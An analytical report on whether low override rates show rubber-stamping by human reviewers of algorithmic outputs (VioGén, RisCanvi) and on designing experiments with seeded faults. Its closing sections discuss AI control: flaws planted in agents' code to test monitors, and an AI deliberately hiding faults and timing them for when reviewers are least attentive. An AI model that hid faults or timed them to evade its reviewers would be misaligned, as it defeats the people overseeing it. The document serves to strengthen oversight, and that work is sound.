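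Officers can raise the software's level but can't lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that investigates the ethical impact of technology, reports that they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a work published in 2014, so it predates the version of the questionnaire that police adopted in 2019. The EDPS repeated it in 2025 as the audit's own finding, and nobody seems to have published a newer figure. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers keep the score, which would mean something different because a few sceptical officers could then account for every change.

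Catalan prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter the risk factors they find. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the software's risk level fits what their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department says the level fits "in 95% of cases, if not more". He doesn't say what period this estimate covers.

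### Why the figures cause concern

Eticas concludes that VioGén's officers are handing their decision over to the software. This matters legally because Spanish law requires auditing and other controls for fully automated public decisions, but not for decisions that involve a person. Eticas argues that VioGén should have independent audits anyway, since people so rarely change the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner in Catalonia would find it very hard to appeal against a score because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. If officials only confirm the scores, the people affected lose these protections without getting a real human decision.

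Critics have evidence besides the 95%. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence, that some rely blindly on the algorithm's result, and that several "low risk" cases ended in homicide. Eticas cites 2020 research in which officers relied more on the scores as the pandemic increased their workload.

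The systems' defenders say that agreement can be justified. Professor López-Ossorio, one of the researchers behind VioGén, told ABC News that officers experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgements. Camps points out that RisCanvi's score doesn't settle whether a prisoner is released, so the prison may not follow a risk level that validators have agreed with. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, says it is about as accurate as human experts. If so, validators who replaced its scores with their own opinions would often not improve them.

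Experienced officers may trust VioGén because it is good or because they rarely find out when it was wrong, and the 95% acceptance rate is compatible with either explanation.

### Different reviewers, same rejection rate

If p is the fault rate, H the catch rate and F the false rejection rate, then

rejection rate = pH + (1 − p)F.

The first term is the share of all outputs that are faulty and rejected, and the second is the share that are sound and rejected. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty.

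| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 1.6% |
| Faulty outputs rejected (of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 9,900) | 198 | 158 |
| Rejection rate | 2.48% | 2.48% |

Reviewer A misses five times as many faults as reviewer B, but a manager who saw only their rejection rates couldn't tell them apart. When faults are this rare, most rejections are mistakes, so a 0.4-percentage-point difference in the false rejection rate cancels out a 40-point difference in the catch rate.

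Even if every rejection is correct, the catch rate can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by the fault rate. A reviewer who rejects 0.3% of outputs when 1% are faulty has therefore missed at least 70% of the faults. But if the rejection rate is above the fault rate, this limit is over 100% and doesn't narrow the range of possible catch rates.

If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves 100 in a row may well have been right every time, because about 37% of batches that size contain no faults, just by chance. For batches of 500, the figure is under 1%.

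### How accurate the scores are

To apply this limit to VioGén or RisCanvi, we need to know how often the scores are wrong. For RisCanvi, AlgorithmWatch cites an official report from 2014, in which the tool gave a medium or high risk level to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended (its sensitivity) and a low one to 57% of those who didn't (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the prisoners the tool flagged did not reoffend.

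These figures are consistent if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, the tool would then have flagged 84 who reoffended and 383 who didn't, and missed 25 who did. If we count every mismatch between score and outcome as an error, about 41% of the scores were wrong. The validators changed 5% of scores, so they could have corrected at most an eighth of the wrong ones.

But that standard is unfair to the validators, who can't know who will reoffend. Of the flagged prisoners, 18% reoffended, compared with about 5% of the others, so the score did separate riskier prisoners from safer ones. A validator could reasonably accept a "medium" level for someone who would probably not reoffend. The 2014 figures also describe an older version of the tool. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* reports that the Catalan government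 now claims a success rate of 75% to 80% for the tool and cites an external audit it commissioned in 2023. A success rate is hard to use here unless it separates prisoners the tool wrongly flagged from those it wrongly cleared.

Errors in VioGén scores are even harder to identify. In 2019 the ministry added a scale for the risk of homicide, with a specificity of 60% and a sensitivity that Eticas prints as .084, probably a misprint for 0.84. If so, the scale flags most cases that end in homicide, but also 40% of the others. Officers in 2014 were accepting scores from a different scale. Police protection also affects outcomes. If a woman rated high-risk gets protection and comes to no harm, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Researchers can't leave a control group of women unprotected to find out which.

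The levels also depend partly on resources. VioGén's designers set the cut-offs to miss few cases, but also to keep the number of women at each level in line with the protection police could provide. An officer who thinks a "low" level is wrong may really be objecting to how little protection it brings.

### What the 95% leaves out

Officers can't lower a VioGén score, so the 95% may include some cases in which they thought the score was too high. They also answer the questionnaire themselves. An officer who believes a woman is in danger could record a doubtful threat by the man as a real one, and then have no need to change the score. RisCanvi's staff could do the same. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and an override rate would not include it.

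A 5% rate of changes is not necessarily small, either. At the end of 2015, the earliest year in Eticas' data, less than 6% of active VioGén cases were at medium risk or above, the levels that require specific police protection. If officers raised 5% of scores, those changes may account for a fair share of these cases, or for none if they only moved women from negligible to low risk.

Low rejection rates can also reflect what managers allow. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. According to EDPS, advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. Advisers under those managers might have disagreed with many of the classifications they approved.

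A higher rejection rate isn't necessarily better. According to testimony on openparliament.ca (2023), Canadian prison staff departed from a security rating scale in 25% of cases, a figure that apparently covers only Black prisoners. They chose a lower security level in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. The staff were willing to overrule the scale, but we can't tell from these percentages whether they were right to.

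EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. People can therefore reject many recommendations without rejecting the bad ones more often than the good ones.

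### Rules, guidance and the 5% warning level

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum rejection rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that auditors examine how far people depend on automated decisions, using VioGén, a risk assessment tool used by Spanish police, as its example. It says that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether officers are judging for themselves. It doesn't give an agreement rate at which auditors should conclude that they aren't.

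The EDPS also suggests that auditors check whether reviewers have enough time and information, whether the organisation encourages them to challenge results, and whether they would do better to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. An employer could do well on all of these checks and still have a low rejection rate because its AI is good.

Some practitioners suggest a threshold of 5%. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* warns that reviewers may be rubber-stamping if they consistently override less than 5% of recommendations where some disagreement is expected. The AI Boardroom Brief uses the same figure, and neither source gives evidence for it. The override rates of about 5% in Spain don't support it either, because nobody knows how many of the accepted scores were faulty. The figure may have been chosen just because it is a round number.

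ThinkTech acknowledges that a low rejection rate could mean the AI is accurate, and suggests comparing it with the rate when the system was new and reviewers were more vigilant. That is better than a fixed threshold, but reviewers may also wrongly reject more outputs at first, as the English mammogram readers did early in a session. If the AI improves after its first months, the early rate will be too high a standard.

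### What a quota would do

A warning level can easily become a target. Suppose an employer tells reviewer A to reject at least 5% of outputs. Out of 10,000, A now has to reject another 252. If A picks them at random from those already approved, about one will be faulty and 251 will be sound.

A more conscientious reviewer would reject the next most suspicious outputs instead. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, A would then catch about 64 faults instead of 50, but wrongly reject about 436 sound outputs instead of 198, which is about 17 more needless rejections for each extra fault caught. This would be worthwhile if missing a fault were more than 17 times as bad as rejecting a sound output, but then the employer could simply tell A how serious a miss is.

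A quota above the fault rate forces even a flawless reviewer to reject sound outputs, especially when the workload is small. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who sees 40 a week and must reject two of them will see no faulty outputs in about two weeks out of three.

Needless rejections can hurt people. A rejection quota for VioGén could make officers raise scores but not lower them, which would give some women more protection but spread a limited number of police more thinly. In a prison, changing a sound score could wrongly count for or against someone's release.

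No experiment described so far has tested a rejection quota, so these are predictions. But staff do respond to targets. EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Officials were supposed to check the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number issued, and many went out without proper review. A rejection quota would reward the opposite decision, and staff could meet it just as carelessly.

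### Measures that reveal more

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes judging reviewers by their catch rate on seeded faults over time and by comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. He adds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That is reasonable to presume over thousands of outputs, but not over 100 if only 1% are faulty. The paper doesn't test either measure in an experiment.

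Comparing a reviewer's rejection rate with the fault rate can reveal a reviewer who rejects far too little, such as one who rejects 0.3% of outputs when 1% are faulty. It can't distinguish between reviewers A and B, whose rejection rate is well above the fault rate. To tell them apart, the employer could have an expert check their rejections. The expert would find about 20% of A's rejections correct, compared with 36% of B's.

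Finding the faults a reviewer missed requires rechecking the outputs they approved, which takes a lot of work when faults are rare. An expert who rechecked 500 of each reviewer's approvals would expect to find two or three faults among A's and one or none among B's, a difference that could easily be luck. If each reviewer instead received 50 seeded faults like the real ones, A would catch about 25 and B about 45, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

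Seeded errors are harder to choose for a risk score, because an attack on a woman rated "low risk" doesn't prove that her score was wrong. Police could instead give officers copies of old case files with a deliberately wrong answer on the form, such as "no" to a question about death threats that the woman had described in her statement. Officers could find this clear error by comparing the form with the statement, and no woman's protection would depend on the result.

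## How an experiment could find a minimum share of rejections

An employer can use fifty seeded faults to see how well its reviewers are doing now, but not how they would do if faults were rarer or more common. Measuring that takes an experiment in which similar people review the same kind of output at different fault rates.

The researchers would first have to decide which minimum they are looking for, because the phrase could refer to any of these questions:

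- How often must the AI really be wrong for people to keep reviewing well?
- If the AI is wrong less often than that, how high must seeded faults raise the experienced fault rate?
- How often do people who review well reject something?

Researchers can set the real and experienced fault rates by choosing what goes into the queue, but they can only record the rejection rate, because reviewers decide what to reject. They could tell reviewers to reject 5% of outputs, but that would test the effect of the instruction. Comparing reviewers who happen to reject a lot with those who reject little wouldn't show whether rejecting outputs keeps people careful, since careful people may find more to reject.

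Real and seeded faults may not affect reviewers in the same way. An experiment could test this by giving one group outputs of which 5% are really faulty, and another group outputs of which 1% are really faulty, with about 42 seeded faults added per 1,000 to bring the total to 5%. If the group with seeds caught a smaller share of the real faults, seeded faults would be a poor substitute for real ones in keeping reviewers careful. Seeds also take time to review, so a group without them should get the same total hours, perhaps for a second reading like the one Chen and Howe used as a comparison.

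### Deciding what counts as good review

Researchers need to define good review in advance, or they could choose the thresholds that make their results look best. For example, they might require a catch rate of at least 80% and a false rejection rate below 5%.

Some people can't meet that standard at any fault rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a formula for the discriminability that a standard requires. Here it is

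d' = z(0.80) + z(0.95) = 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5,

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. The reviewer in the earlier examples, with a d' of 2, would catch only 64% of faults at a false rejection rate of 5%. A pilot study should therefore check that participants are able to meet the standard when faults are common and they have plenty of time.

A reviewer with a d' of 3 can meet it only within a range of fault rates. If the reviewer treats missing a fault and rejecting a sound output as equally bad, and sets the best criterion for the fault rate, the range is about 12% to 39%. Below that range the reviewer misses too many faults, and above it the reviewer rejects too many sound outputs. If a miss is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound output, the range becomes 1.4% to 6%. An experiment could therefore find a minimum of 12% in one job and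 1.4% in another even if no reviewer in either job was complacent.

### The design

The experiment could use fault rates of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Combining these with two time limits, two session lengths and two descriptions of the AI gives 7 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 56 conditions. Testing every combination could show whether, for instance, time pressure does more harm when faults are rare.

Marking student work would be a suitable task. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants a sample solution along with each answer and the AI's mark. Researchers could have several experts agree on the correct marks and then change some to wrong ones. Every group would see the same student answers, and only the share of wrong marks would differ.

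People can learn a fault rate from experience or from instructions, so the experimenters should be careful how they describe the AI to participants. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations from these two sources affect searches differently. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, similarly distinguish between meeting a target repeatedly and expecting to meet it. Telling only some participants the true fault rate would change what they expect without changing how many faults they see.

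Instructions alone can greatly affect how often a reviewer checks facts, at least when the reviewer is an AI. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewed drafts of which 30% had a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and 22.5% of the final drafts had a wrong figure. Each review was a separate session, so the AI could not learn the real rate from experience, as a person might.

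Several other things should stay the same in every condition:

- **Difficulty.** Some faults are much easier to spot than others, so the faults at every rate should come at random from one pool.
- **Feedback.** Feedback after each answer can teach people how rare faults are, and reviewers at work seldom get it. The main experiment should probably give none, and a smaller one could test its effect.
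- **Pay.** Rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity, so every group should gain and lose the same amounts for the same decisions. Stating these amounts also lets researchers work out how strict each person ought to have been.
- **The effort of rejecting.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

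Even if every rejection takes the same effort, a reviewer who sees a fault rate of 50% has far more rejecting to do than one who sees 1%, and may get tired or run short of time. Letting reviewers reject with a single click and no explanation would limit this problem.

Researchers should record which evidence people opened as well as what they decided. They could also occasionally ask people whether their minds were on the task, but only some participants should get these questions, because being asked might make people more attentive. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%.

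### Telling a curve from a threshold

The catch rate may fall smoothly as faults become rarer, with no point below which people stop checking. In that case, the minimum is just the share of rejections at which the catch rate meets whatever standard the researchers chose.

*Counting the Bandages* includes a mathematical model with features of both. The chance that a checker has not yet found a fault falls exponentially with checking time. In the paper's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed fault costs ten hours. Checking then isn't worthwhile below a fault rate of about 0.85%. Above that break-even rate, the best checking time in minutes is

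5 × ln(fault rate / 0.85%).

The catch rate is zero at the break-even fault rate and rises to 15% at a fault rate of 1%, 58% at 2%, 83% at 5% and 92% at 10%. It reaches the 80% standard at just over 4%, but a reviewer who follows this rule is no more complacent at 2% than at 4%. The number of missed faults stays at about 8.5 per 1,000 outputs at every fault rate above the break-even rate, so researchers should report it along with the catch rate.

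Averages can hide a threshold. In the paper's experiment, the AI reviewer checked everything or nothing in almost every review, yet its average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the stated fault rate, much as the model predicts. Similarly, if one person starts checking at a fault rate of 1%, another at 3% and another at 8%, the group's average will look smooth even though each person switched abruptly.

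To see such switches, researchers would need to test each person at several fault rates. They could fit a smooth curve and a step to part of each person's results, then see which better predicts the rest. Catch rates are a poor basis for this because a person who reviews 1,000 outputs at a 1% fault rate sees only ten faults. Records of what people opened are better because they cover every output.

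Seven fault rates are also too few to locate a sudden change. If people began to check much more between 2% and 5%, a second round at 2.5%, 3% and 4% could show whether the change was abrupt. Evidence from simpler tasks gives some reason to expect a gradual change. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for several targets at once and did better "in a graded manner" as a target became more common.

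### How many reviews it takes

Low fault rates make the experiment expensive, because the catch rate depends only on the faulty outputs. To tell a catch rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of faulty outputs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For catch rates of 70% and 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. The table shows how many reviews that takes, and how many hours if each review lasts two minutes.

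| Fault rate | Reviews needed for 353 faulty outputs | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70,600 | 2,350 |
| 1% | 35,300 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 17,650 | 590 |
| 5% | 7,060 | 235 |
| 10% | 3,530 | 118 |
| 20% | 1,765 | 59 |
| 50% | 706 | 24 |

The total is about 137,000 reviews, more than three quarters of them at the two lowest fault rates. Filling all 56 conditions this way would take about 1.1 million reviews. But 137,000 would be enough to find the average effect of the fault rate, because researchers can pool the eight combinations of the other factors. Testing whether time pressure lowers the catch rate by 10 percentage points more at one fault rate than at another would take about four times as many faulty outputs at each of the two rates.

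These figures treat every review as independent, although a careless person tends to miss fault after fault. If each person reviews m faulty outputs, and one person's results have a correlation of ρ, researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten faulty outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 1% condition then needs about 67 people who review 1,000 outputs each. Ignoring the correlation would make the results look more certain than they are. *Counting the Bandages* simulated a study of time savings in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

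An experiment can need fewer participants if each person works at more than one fault rate, because each serves as their own comparison. In Peltier and Becker's letter search, the same 141 students caught 40% of targets when 10% of displays had one and 58% when half did. Judging by how much the students varied, a similar experiment could detect a difference of 10 percentage points with about 25 people who did both conditions, or with two separate groups of about 64 people each. But habits from one fault rate can carry over to the next, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, so the order should vary and the sessions should be on different days.

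Researchers also need enough sound outputs to tell better discrimination from greater willingness to reject. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs measures d' with a standard error of about 0.25 if people catch half the faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs. Raising the number of sound outputs to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, but two groups would still have to differ by about 0.65 in d' for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 5% false rejection rate, a difference that large means one group catches 50% of faults and the other catches 74%.

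### The same test after different histories

Researchers could need fewer reviews at low fault rates by giving everyone the same final test. Each person might review 200 outputs at their assigned fault rate, then 20 test outputs containing five faults. About 71 people per fault rate would supply the 353 test faults needed, in about 15,600 reviews. That is less than half as many reviews as direct measurement takes at a 1% fault rate, and less than a quarter as many at 0.5%. At 5% and above, the final test method takes more reviews than direct measurement, so the total for all seven rates falls only to about 109,000.

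The test has to resemble the work people reviewed before it. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people switch between two searches. One had a target in 10, 50 or 90% of displays, and the other always had a target in 50%. The prevalence in one search affected performance in the other only when the items in the two searches looked alike. If people reviewed marked essays first and computer code afterwards, the fault rate in the essays might not affect how carefully they reviewed the code.

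The test may also make people more careful once they notice that a quarter of the outputs are wrong, so researchers should analyse the first test fault separately from the rest. They should also vary how many sound outputs separate the test from the last fault before it, because the extra care that follows a failure may fade as quickly as it seemed to in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Giving each person only one test fault would avoid most of this, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers a single dangerous command. But the experiment would then need 353 people for each fault rate, or about 2,500 in all.

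### What researchers have already proposed

Nobody seems to have published or registered an experiment that tests people reviewing AI output across this range of fault rates. UK AISI asks for trials with human auditors, but its agenda lists none under way.

In the most similar plan, published in May 2026, 200 people would check an AI's work on simulated phishing emails. The experiment would test whether long runs of correct outputs make people worse at noticing when the AI fails, but finding a minimum share of rejections would require testing several fault rates. If each person sees only one failure, researchers comparing two groups of 100 could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 percentage points or more.

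Anthis and colleagues preregistered an experiment with three AI error rates, but they measured participants' bids to use the AI, so their results don't include the share of AI errors that participants caught.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI plant flaws throughout their AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. Each company would then report what share got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the proposal, has tested automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors.

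These tests would measure the current catch rate, but a company would have to vary the number of planted flaws to learn how that number affects the catch rate. The reviewers might also see too few items. At Anthropic, according to figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and people review about 50 of them. If a tenth of those 50 contained planted flaws, collecting 353 planted flaws would take about 70 weeks. The monitors also choose what people see, so the fault rate among reviewed records may be much higher than in the agents' work as a whole. An experiment for this job should use the rate among reviewed records.

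Gan and Gan propose following teams over a longer period. Every team would eventually get an automated checking tool, in random order, and researchers would repeatedly test how well people found errors without it. Their main concern is that people lose skill when a tool does most of the checking, but an employer could use the same design to test seeded faults. Each team would start receiving them at a different, randomly chosen time, and the teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

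### From the laboratory to the job

Students and online volunteers may be more careless than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that several studies that found automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey compares only about a dozen studies, and their tasks differed. Professionals can have serious lapses too, as the radiologists reading mammograms showed. A sensible compromise would be to measure the whole curve with students and then test professionals at two or three of the fault rates.

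An experiment lasting a few hours can't show what happens over months. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several hospitals. After doctors began using AI to help detect growths, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost skill or put in less effort, or their patients may have changed. If months of working with AI do weaken people's ability to recognise faults, a fault rate that keeps new reviewers careful may not be enough for experienced ones.

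Companies could track this without running an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they record each defect in AI-produced research work, the kind of human review the work had, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards or in use. These records would include real faults that nobody thought to plant. But a fall in recorded defects could mean either that reviewers were catching more or that people had stopped looking for defects.

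The faults also have to be realistic. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading a log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. An experiment with only obvious faults would probably set the minimum too low, and one that relied on people's confidence could overlook the errors they missed.

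Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how many real flaws people catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Flaws that an AI hides on purpose may be even harder to catch. UK AISI suggests testing auditors on real security weaknesses in code they don't know, or on suspicious behaviour by AI agents in a simulated setting. Gan and Gan note that researchers already create attacks to test AI control schemes, and that these attacks could serve as planted flaws.

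An AI trying to get a fault past reviewers might also wait until they were least likely to notice it. Gan and Gan illustrate the danger by simulating an organisation whose automated checker sometimes stops working. The organisation misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% when the checker fails after working well for a long time. A reviewer who catches 85% of faults over a whole session might likewise catch only half of those in the last ten minutes. For work in which an AI might deliberately hide faults, the experiment should apply the 80% standard to the worst part of the session.
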